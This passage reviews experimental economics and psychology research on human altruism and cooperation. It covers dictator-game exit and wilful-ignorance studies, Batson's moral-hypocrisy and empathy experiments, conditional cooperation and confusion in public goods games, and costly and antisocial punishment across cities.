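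Discomfort about the recipient's expectations does not explain all the giving. Under the formula, a dictator who gives μ only because the recipient expects it ends up with 10 − μ. Leaving is worth 9, which is better whenever μ is more than $1. If discomfort were the only motive, everyone who had decided to give more than $1 should have left, but 26 of the 43 givers stayed and gave. They may have cared about the recipient, felt that backing out would be mean, or been embarrassed to back out in front of the experimenter. In the private game, where no recipient could expect anything, 13 of the 24 dictators still gave. Their average gift of $1.79 was below the $2.67 in the comparable ordinary game, but with so few people the difference could be chance. When Winking combined these data with his own, he still found only weak evidence that privacy makes people more likely to give nothing.

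Dana and colleagues describe an older field experiment by Gaertner that shows the same avoidance outside the dictator game. A Black caller phoned white Americans, said he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime, and asked them to call him a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

### Choosing not to know

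A dictator who leaves the game knows that the recipient will get nothing. In 2007 Dana, Weber and Kuang ran an experiment in which dictators could avoid knowing how their choice affected the recipient. *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* (2023), the published plan for a later experiment, describes their design. The dictator chose between option A, which paid him $6, and option B, which paid him $5. In the ordinary version he could see that A would give the recipient $1 and B would give her $5, and about three quarters of dictators chose B. In the hidden version there was an even chance that the recipient's amounts were swapped, in which case A was best for both players. The dictator could click a button to find out whether they were swapped, at no cost.

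Someone who chooses B in the ordinary version gives up $1 so that the recipient gets $4 more. If he clicks the button and then does whatever is best for the recipient, he earns $5.50 on average and she always gets $5. If he chooses A without looking, he earns $6 and she gets $3 on average. Clicking therefore costs him 50 cents on average and gains her $2, which is the same rate as in the ordinary version. If three quarters of people accept that rate because they care about the recipient, about three quarters should click.

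Yet 44 per cent of dictators did not click, according to *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025). Fear of the recipient's disappointment is a poor explanation, because the recipient never learned whether the dictator had clicked. He could have looked and then chosen A without her knowing, so his ignorance protected only his opinion of himself.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the result. Grossman and Hua found that 1,492 of 3,332 people in 14 studies, or 45 per cent, stayed ignorant. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues with 6,531 participants, put the figure at 40 per cent and found that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant than when everyone was informed.

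However, how many people stay ignorant depends heavily on the details of the experiment. In the 14 studies, the share ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. It falls sharply when people must choose whether to look, instead of remaining ignorant by default. In an experiment by Lind and colleagues with donations to a charity, 78 per cent of dictators looked, and being able to stay ignorant made no significant difference to their generosity. *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* also found no significant effect in its first attempt, with 116 pairs of players. Its pilot studies suggested that changes in wording or screen design could shift the share who stayed ignorant from almost nobody to a majority. People are probably not determined to find an excuse if a different screen layout is enough to remove it.

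People may also fail to click for reasons other than wanting an excuse. Vu and colleagues inferred selfishness partly from the fact that people who stay ignorant usually take option A, which pays them more. But tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, point out that anyone who hasn't looked has no reason to choose anything else. The recipient's expected payment is $3 either way, so A makes sense whether the person wanted an excuse or just wasn't paying attention.

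They therefore gave 878 online participants the chance to stay ignorant in several situations. When the choice was between their own money and a charity's, 23 per cent did not look. When they were dividing money between two charities, and so had no selfishness to excuse, 20 per cent did not look. Even when one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other, 13 per cent did not find out which it was. Of the people who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, only about a fifth fitted the pattern of excuse-seeking, in that they stayed ignorant only in that situation and had been generous when fully informed.

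Inattention cannot be the whole explanation. Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found that many people looked at the other person's payoffs only after making their choice, and that some would pay to stay ignorant. Evidently the first group was curious and the second was attentive. Self-image therefore explains some wilful ignorance, but much less than the original 44 per cent suggested.

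### When taking is allowed

Dictators can also find an excuse in the options available to them. In the ordinary game, giving nothing is the meanest option. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave dictators at the University of Maryland $10 and recipients $5, and varied whether dictators could only give money or also take it.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average result |
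|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| Give or take up to $5, after both players had earned their money | 47 | 6% | $1.00 taken |

(Some later accounts put the third game's share of givers at 5 per cent, but List reports five people out of 50.)

In List's dictator game, the dictator started with $10 and the recipient with $5. The share of dictators who gave money fell by half when List added the option of taking a dollar from the recipient. Bardsley had found the same effect earlier, with dictators who could give up to seven units or take up to two. These results contradict any theory in which people care only about who ends up with how much. Under such a theory, a dictator gives $1 because he prefers a split of $9 and $6 to one of $10 and $5. The option to take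 a dollar changes neither split, so he should still prefer giving $1 to giving nothing. He is also unlikely to take the dollar, since he gave because he thought he had too much.

List suggests that people infer what is expected of them from the options they are given. Someone who is allowed to take $5 and takes nothing can feel that he has behaved rather well. He may be responding to his self-image or to what he thinks the recipient expects, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

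The game with earned money reflects better on people than the share of givers suggests. Both players first spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity, which earned the dictator $10 and the recipient $5. Only 13 of the 47 dictators then took any of the recipient's money, and 66 per cent neither gave nor took. Most people saw no duty to share their wages with a stranger, but they would not take the stranger's wages either. Stoop's experiment with misdelivered envelopes also suggests that people are reluctant to take money that belongs to someone else.

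### The coin and the mirror

The psychologist Daniel Batson defined moral hypocrisy as the desire to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires. In 1997 he and his colleagues asked each student to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a participant they would not meet. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered no reward. The other participant would believe that chance had decided who got which task.

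In one version, the experimenters told students that most people thought a coin toss was the fairest method, and gave them a coin. Ten of the 20 students tossed it. Nine of those ten gave themselves the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't toss it. If all ten had followed a fair toss, the chance of nine or more getting the better task would have been about 1 per cent (11/1,024). Some students almost certainly tossed again, or decided what heads meant after seeing the result. Even so, the students who tossed the coin rated their decision as more moral than the others rated theirs.

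Two years later, Batson's group put some students in front of a mirror. About 85 per cent of those who tossed the coin without a mirror got the better task, compared with half of those who tossed it in front of one, as expected from a fair coin. Caviola and Faulmüller (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy in economic games*, suggest that the mirror made the gap between the students' conduct and their standards too obvious to ignore. Only about ten students in each group tossed the coin, but if the result is right, it counts against a purely cynical reading, because the mirror added no witness or penalty. It apparently made students fair by making it harder for them to deceive themselves, which could only work if they already wanted to think of themselves as fair.

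### Helping when it is easy to leave

Batson spent much of his career defending an apparently opposite claim, the empathy-altruism hypothesis. It holds that empathic concern, a feeling of sympathy and tenderness for someone in need, produces psychological altruism towards that person. The main rival explanation is that people help to relieve their own distress at watching someone suffer. The test is again whether they can leave. Someone who wants only to end her own distress can do so by leaving, even though that doesn't help the victim.

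In the best-known experiment, which Batson and colleagues published in 1981, 44 women students watched a young woman, Elaine, who seemed to be receiving electric shocks but was actually an actress on videotape. Elaine explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had made shocks especially hard for her to bear, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students knew they could leave after watching two of the ten rounds of shocks, while others expected to watch all ten. To vary empathy, the experimenters told some students that Elaine's values and interests were similar to theirs and told others that they were different.

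| Share who offered to take the shocks | Could leave after two rounds | Would have to watch all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Most students with little empathy left if they could, but those with more empathy stayed and offered to take the shocks even though they were free to leave.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues objected that people who feel empathy may merge the other person with themselves. A student who sees part of herself in Elaine is then, in a sense, helping herself. In experiments they published in 1997, empathy no longer predicted helping after accounting for how much "oneness" people felt with the person in need. Batson and colleagues replied the same year with experiments in which empathy increased helping whether or not the person in need belonged to the participant's group,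 and measures of merging did not explain the effect. The objection also has a conceptual weakness, because a student who volunteers to take Elaine's shocks knows that she will feel them and Elaine won't. Her feeling of oneness may be little more than closeness, and people can want a close friend's good for the friend's own sake.

Cialdini's group had raised another objection in 1987, that empathy makes people sad and that helping relieves this sadness while leaving does not. When they cheered up empathic participants with money or praise before asking for help, the participants helped less. Batson and colleagues responded by telling some participants that they were about to watch a film that would improve their mood whether or not they helped. Those who felt more empathy still helped more. A related worry is that leaving is not an escape, because people still remember what they saw. Stocks,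 Lishner and Decker addressed this in 2009 by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget the other person's trouble. Empathic participants still helped.

Batson's group also tested self-image directly in studies published in 1988. They gave participants a good excuse not to help, which was that most people already asked had refused. Participants with little empathy used the excuse, while those with more empathy largely did not. Another study compared how participants felt when they spared the other person shocks and when chance did. Someone who wants to feel like a rescuer should be a little disappointed when chance does it, but empathic participants were about as pleased in both cases.

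A desire for the other person's good fits most of these results without adjustment. A sceptic can always suggest another selfish motive, or different ones for different experiments, but each new suggestion has to fit all the earlier results too. The evidence is weaker on how far the results extend. Many of these experiments had about ten people in each condition, and participants had just seen or heard about a particular person in trouble. In dictator games and the coin-toss experiments, participants neither saw the other person nor heard their story.

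This is also why Batson's two sets of findings are compatible. Empathy is concern for a particular person, and may not make people fairer. In a 1995 experiment, his group let participants move a seriously ill child up a waiting list, ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer. A third of those who had listened to her story with detachment moved her up, compared with 73 per cent of those who had imagined how she felt.

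### Do these findings refute social preferences?

Caviola and Faulmüller use the dictator experiments and the coin tosses to argue against social preferences, the idea that people care about how others fare as an end in itself. They reason that if people did, their choices would not depend on what a recipient expects or on whether they can use ignorance as an excuse. Because these things do affect choices, Caviola and Faulmüller conclude that people primarily pursue self-interest, as long as they can still appear fair to others and to themselves.

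The first premise holds only in theories where people care about nothing but the final division of money. It fails for people with mixed motives. Suppose a man values each dollar a stranger receives at 60 cents, and would pay another 60 cents to avoid giving the stranger a dollar less than expected. If the stranger expects a dollar, giving it is worth $1.20 to the man, so he gives it. If the stranger expects nothing, giving a dollar is worth only 60 cents to him, so he keeps it, even though he cares about the stranger just as much.

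The second premise, that choices depend on expectations and excuses, is true on average but not of most people. Two thirds of Dana and colleagues' dictators turned down the $9. In the experiment by tho Pesch and colleagues, 61 per cent were generous to the charity both when fully informed and when they could have stayed ignorant, 19 per cent were selfish both times, and 17 per cent were generous only when informed. The 61 per cent figure is probably too high for people in general, because less prosocial participants were more likely to drop out. Some of the other evidence that Caviola and Faulmüller cite is irrelevant, such as an ultimatum game in which proposers offered less when responders could see only some of the coins. Those proposers may simply have realised that responders were less likely to refuse a low offer.

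Dana and colleagues draw a milder conclusion from their own results. They say earlier research may have overstated people's concern for others, but they do not doubt that some of that concern is genuine.

The step from these premises to hypocrisy also relies on treating one's own expectations as just another audience. But wanting to be fair differs from wanting to believe that one is fair. A woman who wants to be fair needs to know how her choice will affect the other person, because otherwise she may be unfair by mistake, whereas one who wants only to feel fair is better off not asking. According to James Sliwa's press release for the American Psychological Association on a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, people who chose to learn the consequences were 7 percentage points more generous than people whom the experimenters informed automatically. Those who choose to learn the consequences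 seem, on the whole, to be people who intend to act on what they learn.

Wanting to be a good person is not strictly altruism, but it doesn't depend on being seen. Someone made invisible by Gyges' ring still knows what he has done. Dana and colleagues note that his victims, unlike recipients in a standard dictator game, may not realise that anyone wronged them. The private dictator game comes closest to this situation, and a little over half of the players still gave.

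## Reciprocity: cooperating with people one will not meet again

In the dictator game, only one player makes a decision, so that player has no one else's choices to respond to. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, every player decides, so players can help those who help and withhold help from those who don't. This is reciprocity, and people may practise it for two different reasons.

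People reciprocate either because they expect to gain from it later or because they prefer to treat others as others have treated them. A grocer who lets a regular customer pay next week is protecting his trade, so his reciprocity is strategic. A motorist who sends wine to the stranger who pulled her car out of a ditch 300 miles from home has the second motive, since she expects nothing back.

Selfishness and a taste for reciprocity can produce the same behaviour until the last meeting. Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma twice, with the payoffs worked out earlier: 32 each if both cooperate, 20 each if both defect, and 36 for a defector whose partner cooperates and gets 16. One player cooperates first and then copies the other's previous move. A selfish opponent earns 36 + 20 = 56 by defecting twice, but 32 + 36 = 68 by cooperating first and then defecting. An opponent with a taste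 for reciprocity also cooperates in the first round, but she cooperates again in the second and earns 64.

By cooperating early, the selfish player gains 12 if his partner is a copier and loses 4 if his partner always defects. Even if he is unsure of his partner, he can therefore expect to gain whenever he thinks the chance of a copier is above one in four. David Kreps and three colleagues published a general argument of this kind in 1982. Early cooperation in a repeated game may therefore be purely self-interested.

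### Cooperation in a single round

People still cooperate in one-shot games, which remove the strategic motive for doing so. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had 44 Zurich students play a four-person public goods game once. The students contributed an average of 6.7 of their 20 tokens, or 33.5 per cent. Hoenow's Namibian villagers, who also played a single round, gave 33 to 44 per cent. Marwell and Ames, who ran some of the earliest one-shot public goods experiments, found that people contributed about half. Contributions of a third to a half are thus fairly typical.

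*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that raising the marginal per capita return, which increases the group's gain from each token, had no significant effect on contributions in one-time games. People who give because they want the group to have more money would normally give more when that return rises, so these contributions don't seem to come from a careful weighing of other people's gains. The result is consistent with people contributing what they regard as a decent share.

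Cooperation also depends on whether the payoffs are gains or losses. Kuper-Smith and Korn (2025), in *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, raised or lowered every payoff by the same amount, which leaves the dilemma unchanged. People defected more when defecting let them avoid a loss, even if it imposed a loss on the other person. The one-shot decisions in this study were hypothetical, but people also avoided losses in the repeated games, which were paid.

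### Partners and strangers

If people cooperate mainly to encourage cooperation later, they should contribute more in a group that stays together. In *Why free ride?*, Andreoni (1988) tested this and found that they contributed less. Participants played in groups of five, and each received 50 tokens per round. A kept token earned its owner one cent, while a contributed token earned every member of the group half a cent. Thirty people kept the same partners for ten rounds, while a computer reshuffled another 40 after every round.

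| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 10 | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners: average contribution | 24.1 | 18.4 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 16.6 |
| Strangers: average contribution | 25.4 | 23.1 | 19.7 | 12.2 | 20.7 |
| Partners: share giving nothing | 17% | 33% | 40% | 70% | 34% |
| Strangers: share giving nothing | 15% | 15% | 25% | 43% | 21% |

Strangers gave more than partners in every round. Andreoni then surprised half of his participants by announcing that there was time for ten more rounds, though he had the budget for only three. The partners' contributions immediately returned to within 0.2 tokens of their first-round level. The strangers' contributions rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, but fell to 5.3 two rounds later. So the partners did care that they would play together again, even though this had not made them more generous than strangers overall.

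Later experiments produced conflicting results. When Croson (1996), in *Partners and strangers revisited*, repeated the design with groups of four, partners gave more. Andreoni and Croson (2008), in *Partners versus Strangers*, list 13 comparisons. Partners gave more in five, strangers gave more in four, and four found no difference. Andreoni and Croson doubt that strategic reputation-building explains much of this, because other experiments suggest that people learn its value only after playing several repeated games. They put more weight on Palfrey and Prisbrey's finding that strangers behave more erratically, which would scatter the results in both directions.

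Partner matching may also have a drawback that offsets its benefit. A partner group that starts badly keeps the same members, whereas a stranger grouped with free riders joins a new group in the next round. Two of Andreoni's six partner groups ended with nobody contributing.

### Comparing experiments across six decades

An experiment with a few dozen people can't settle the matter, so Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and cooperation*, collected 2,340 average cooperation rates from prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with 229,528 participants in all. They used a regression to examine which features of an experiment were associated with more cooperation.

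*Institutions and Cooperation* measures cooperation on the logit scale, which turns a rate p into ln(p / (1 − p)). A feature with a coefficient of 0.31 would raise a cooperation rate of 50 per cent to about 58 per cent, and a coefficient of 0.87 would raise it to about 70 per cent. The main model lets some features change the effect of others, so each coefficient describes a particular kind of game. The supplement also gives a model without these interactions.

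| Feature | Main model | Games that this figure describes | Simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players can communicate | 0.87 | Those with the sharpest conflict of interest | 0.53 |
| Sanctions (fines or rewards) | 0.31 | Those between strangers | 0.46 |
| Partner matching | −0.22, not reliable | Those without sanctions or payment for results | 0.02, not reliable |
| Additional effect of sanctions among partners | 0.21 | Those between partners | – |

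Communication increases cooperation less when the conflict of interest is weaker. Jin and colleagues measure the conflict with an index, K, which runs from 0, the sharpest conflict, to 1. For a prisoner's dilemma, K is (R − P) / (T − S). In the four-person game with 20 tokens, K is each player's gain from full cooperation, 32 − 20, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible earnings, 44 − 8, which is one third. In the main model, the effect of communication is then about 0.87 − 0.70 × ⅓ = 0.64, enough to raise a cooperation rate of 50 per cent to 65.

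Partner matching by itself made no reliable difference, but sanctions worked better among partners. The combined coefficient for sanctions among partners is 0.31 + 0.21 = 0.52, which would take a group from 50 to 63 per cent. A plausible reason is that people who fine a partner also warn him about their later encounters, while fining a stranger mostly benefits whoever meets him next.

A comparison on this scale can show that a pattern holds across many laboratories, but not that the type of matching caused the difference, because nobody randomly assigned experiments to partner or stranger matching. For example, experiments with partner matching are older on average, and cooperation in these games has risen over the decades. Jin and colleagues adjusted for the year, but they could adjust only for what the original articles reported, and their model explains about an eighth of the variation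 in cooperation.

Averaging over rounds may also hide a benefit of partner matching. Jin and colleagues count one-shot games as stranger matching. These games include only a first decision, while the average for a repeated game usually includes the late rounds, after cooperation has fallen. Andreoni's partners gave 48 per cent of their tokens in the first round but an average of 33 per cent over all ten.

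Comparisons within a single experiment avoid most of these problems. Jin and colleagues found 22 comparisons, from only ten studies, between people who kept the same partners and people whose partners changed. Those who kept the same partners cooperated more, by 0.46 standard deviations, but the effects varied so much that a new experiment could easily find the reverse. There were also signs that studies with no effect had gone unpublished. For communication they had 191 comparisons from 76 studies, with an average effect of 0.46, and for punishment 214 from 91 studies, with an average of 0.60. A shared future probably encourages cooperation somewhat, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for communication and punishment.

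### Measuring conditional cooperation

A taste for reciprocity may explain more cooperation than the prospect of meeting again does. Fischbacher and colleagues designed their one-shot game to measure this taste. Each student first decided how many of the 20 tokens to contribute, without knowing what anyone else would do. Students then filled in a 21-row table with what they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three members, from 0 to 20.

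One member of each group was then chosen by die roll. That person's contribution came from the table, and the other three contributed what they had first decided. If those three had put in 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the average was 6, and the fourth member contributed whatever he had written in the row for 6. Since anyone could be chosen, everyone had a financial reason to take every row seriously.

The table takes effect after the others have decided, and there is no later round, so nothing written in it can influence what they do. A selfish person should therefore write 0 in all 21 rows.

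| Type | Pattern in the table | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | Give more as the others give more | 22 | 50% |
| Free riders | Give 0 in every row | 13 | 30% |
| Hump-shaped | Give more up to an average of about 10, then less | 6 | 14% |
| Others | No clear pattern, or one token throughout | 3 | 7% |

Only four students matched the others' average contribution exactly. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than that average, and gave more in only 12 per cent of their rows.

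In the first, ordinary decision, a selfish player might contribute in order to get more out of the person whose table counts, but he would lose tokens by doing so. Adding three tokens raises the average of the three by one, and a perfect matcher responds with one more token. The selfish player loses 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 tokens on his own contribution and gets back 0.4 from the matcher's.

In the ordinary decision, conditional cooperators gave 8.4 tokens on average and free riders 2.0, so people's answers in the table give some indication of how they behave without it. The sample was small, with 44 students at one university, but later studies have found an even higher proportion of conditional cooperators. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) cites a review by Thöni and Volk in which the average was 62 per cent.

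### How cooperation collapses

Contributions fall over time in almost every repeated public goods game without sanctions. A fixed mixture of types of player can produce this decline, even if no one becomes more selfish.

Take three conditional cooperators who each contribute the previous round's group average, and one free rider who never contributes. In the first round the three are optimistic and put in all 20 tokens. The group average is 60 ÷ 4 = 15. In the second round they put in 15 each, and the average is 45 ÷ 4 = 11.25. In the third they put in 11.25 each, and it is 33.75 ÷ 4 = 8.4. Each round the average shrinks by a quarter, so in round t it is

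15 × 0.75^(t − 1),

and by the tenth round it is 1.1 tokens. An observer who saw only that round would take all four for selfish people. Yet three of them have followed the same rule from beginning to end, and would have gone on giving 20 tokens for ever if the fourth had done so.

Contributions can fall even without a free rider. If all four players start at 20 tokens and then give 90 per cent of the previous round's average, roughly the self-serving bias that Fischbacher and colleagues observed, the average falls to 7.7 tokens by the tenth round.

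The free rider in the first group earns about 291 tokens over ten rounds. If he had contributed everything each time, the others would have kept matching him and he would have earned 320. Contributing everything for seven rounds and nothing for the last three would have earned him about 340. Other people's willingness to reciprocate therefore gives a selfish person a reason to cooperate for a while among partners. This reason nearly disappears among strangers, because the people he encourages mostly go on to play with someone else.

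In this game, conditional cooperators can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which also hurts the other conditional cooperators. Fehr and Gächter found that contributions recover when players can fine free riders directly.

*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* gives a rival account of the decline in contributions, in which most players want to make money and gradually learn that contributing loses it. Its experiment varied whether players could see their own earnings and whether they could see what the others gave. Contributions fell most when players could see their earnings, whether or not they could also see what the others gave.

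Learning alone does not easily explain what happened when Andreoni unexpectedly restarted his experiment. Contributions among the partners had fallen over ten rounds, but after the restart they returned to their starting level. People who had just learned that contributing loses money would not raise their contributions again, but people who hoped that the others would make a fresh start might. Learning and reactions to others' contributions probably both play a part in the decline.

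### Are the cooperators confused?

Learning matters only if players misunderstand the game at first, and many apparently do. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. Someone who understands the game and cooperates out of concern for others should give a computer nothing. The participants still divided into the same types as before, and those who misunderstood the game cooperated more.

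The 2022 experiment on the strategy method (the contribution table) repeated this test with 845 participants in Lausanne. Each filled in the table twice, once for a group of humans and once for a group with three computers that contributed at random. Before playing with the computers, they had to click a button to confirm that they understood who was in the group.

| | With humans | With computers |
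|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Contributions to computers averaged 89 per cent of those to humans. Only 7 per cent of participants cooperated conditionally with humans and gave computers nothing, as someone who understood the game and wanted to reciprocate would. This test is rather strict, because contributing a single token in any of the 21 rows for computers meant failing it, but its strictness can't explain why the average contributions were so close.

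Many players seem to mistake the public goods game for one in which contributing makes money as long as the others contribute too. A selfish player in such a game should match the others, which would explain why confused players match even a computer. The table may encourage the mistake, since having to fill in 21 separate answers suggests that the answers should differ.

Other estimates of confusion are lower. In a 1995 experiment, Andreoni paid some players according to how their earnings ranked in the group, so cooperating could only lower their rank. By comparing them with players paid in the usual way, he attributed at least a third of cooperation to confusion and at least 43 per cent to a preference for cooperating. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, had people play with computers and attributed about half of cooperation to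 confusion, with a larger share in the early rounds.

All the computer experiments treat a contribution to a computer as a pure mistake, but it may not be one. Houser and Kurzban note that such a contribution saves the experimenter money, which some participants might intend. Others may carry over a habit formed among people. If a participant wrongly believes that contributing earns him more money, that belief is enough to make him contribute to humans too, so any concern he also has for them may never appear as a difference between what he gives to humans and what he gives to computers.

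Two groups of researchers tried to remove the confusion and measure how much people still contributed. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategy would earn them the most and which would earn the group the most. This changed neither their contribution tables nor what they gave in a repeated game. If people contributed because they didn't know that free riding would earn them more, telling them should have reduced their contributions.

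Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants extra training and required them to answer every quiz question correctly before starting. Participants then gave significantly more to humans than to computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences play the crucial role in games with humans, and suggest that those who still gave to computers were mostly following a social norm.

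Two replies appeared within months. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that only 4 per cent of participants in the second experiment failed Wang and colleagues' own test of understanding, but 74 per cent failed the question that Burton-Chellew and colleagues had used. That question asks whether a player's most profitable contribution in a round depends on what the others contribute, and the right answer is no. Strømland and colleagues think that many players wrongly believe they can influence the others within the round. A hurried reader might also say yes because his earnings do depend on the others' contributions, so the question may exaggerate the confusion. But in a separate study of 2,042 people, about 40 per cent gave the wrong answer to a question like Wang and colleagues' own.

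Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues did not run a comparison group with ordinary instructions, so nobody can tell how much confusion the training removed. They add that participants still gave substantial amounts to computers. In their *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*, Wang and colleagues maintain that confusion should not be used to explain cooperation.

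The critics are right that misunderstanding is common. In one of Kuper-Smith and Korn's online experiments, 902 people played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a simpler game, and only 447 were left after the researchers excluded everyone who got any of four test questions wrong. Asking people whether they understood does little to detect misunderstanding, since only 2.8 per cent of participants in the study of increasing benefits said they had not fully understood the task.

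But confusion does not account for all the cooperation. In the last round of Andreoni's game, nine of the 30 partners still contributed, giving 19 of their 50 tokens on average. Five of those nine had given nothing in some earlier round, so they presumably knew that they could keep everything. The dictator game offers a further check, because it is obvious to players that they lose whatever they give. If confusion explains half of what people contribute in one-shot public goods games, the remainder is 17 to 25 per cent of their money. That is close to the 14 to 22 per cent that dictators seem to give in private, although a contribution to a public good, unlike a dictator's gift, gains the group more than it costs the giver.

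## Punishment: paying to make others behave

Costly punishment, meaning paying to reduce another person's payoff, lets players in a public goods game act against a free rider without contributing less themselves. Cooperation in groups that contain selfish people may depend on it. But punishing a free rider also benefits the group at the punisher's expense, because everyone gains if the free rider starts contributing and only the punisher pays. So even if punishment sustains cooperation, we still need to explain why anyone punishes.

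### Adding and removing fines

Fehr and Gächter had their Zurich students play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some students played the punishment rounds first, and others played them second. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member of the group had contributed and could then assign one another punishment points. Each point destroyed a tenth of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher one token, three points cost four, and ten points cost 30.

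Quite small fines can cancel the gain from free riding. A lone free rider among three full contributors earns 44 tokens, 12 more than if he had contributed. Three punishment points take away 30 per cent of that, or 13.2 tokens, leaving him worse off than if he had contributed. Assigning all three points would cost a single contributor four tokens, while three contributors who assigned one point each would pay one token each. But each of them would earn more by leaving the punishment to someone else. If all the players are selfish and know that the others are too, nobody punishes, so no fine deters free riding and nobody contributes.

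The students behaved very differently:

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Strangers who began without punishment were giving about 2 tokens by the tenth round. Their contributions jumped as soon as Fehr and Gächter introduced fines, and reached 13 tokens by the end. Those who began with fines immediately gave much less when the fines stopped. In one partner group, all four members gave nothing in the last round without punishment and everything in the last round with it.

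The heaviest fines went to the people who contributed least. Partners who gave at least 14 tokens less than the rest of their group received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cut their earnings for the round by about two thirds. A partner may have a selfish reason to impose fines, since she benefits if the free rider gives more next time. A stranger has almost no such reason, and a "perfect stranger" has none. Fehr and Gächter report that neither contributions nor punishment differed significantly between the two stranger conditions. In a second experiment, published in 2002, they again ruled out later gains for the punisher. Cooperation flourished when people could punish but otherwise broke down, and they concluded that people punish because free riding makes them angry.

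Most players in these games both contribute and punish, but some may contribute only because they fear being fined. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2021), in *Decoupling cooperation and punishment in humans*, tested this by making a minority of players immune to punishment. On average, the immune players learned to stop contributing even though others in their group were cooperating at high levels, whereas conditional cooperators would have kept matching the group. Many immune players also continued to fine others, so their willingness to punish did not mean they would cooperate themselves.

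### Punishing the people who contribute

In Zurich the fines fell mostly on free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that this is not so everywhere. They ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. A token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target. These seven cities show the range of results:

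| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment increased contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five.

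Students fined free riders about equally hard in most places. The cities differed far more in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but some people in Muscat and Athens fined generous players as heavily as free riders. Players have little reason to give more if they expect a fine whatever they give, and the more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its students contributed when fines were possible (rank correlation −0.90).

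Revenge is a likely motive. Players never learned who had fined them, but a free rider could guess that it was one of the contributors. Across the cities as a whole, people who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. Others may have cared mainly about earning more than the other players, which would have given them a reason to fine anybody, because each token spent on a fine cost the target three.

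Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the power to punish helps a group only if its members already share strong norms of cooperation, though with students from only 15 countries they could not establish causation. When fines were not possible, students in Muscat gave slightly more than students in Boston. When fines were possible, they gave only about half as much as the Boston students, because the two groups used fines differently.

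### When fines cost more than they gain

A group can contribute more and still end up poorer, because punishment destroys money. In Herrmann and colleagues' game, each token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Each extra token contributed earns the group a net 0.6 tokens. The group therefore breaks even only if each token spent on punishment brings in nearly seven extra tokens of contributions (4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 6.7).

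Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, investigated when fines are worth their cost. Earlier experimenters had usually varied one or two features of the game at a time, but this team varied 14 together, including the size of the group (from 2 to 20 players), the number of rounds (from 1 to 30), and whether players could talk in a chat window. They tested 360 versions on 7,100 online participants. The versions came in pairs, identical except that players could punish in only one of them.

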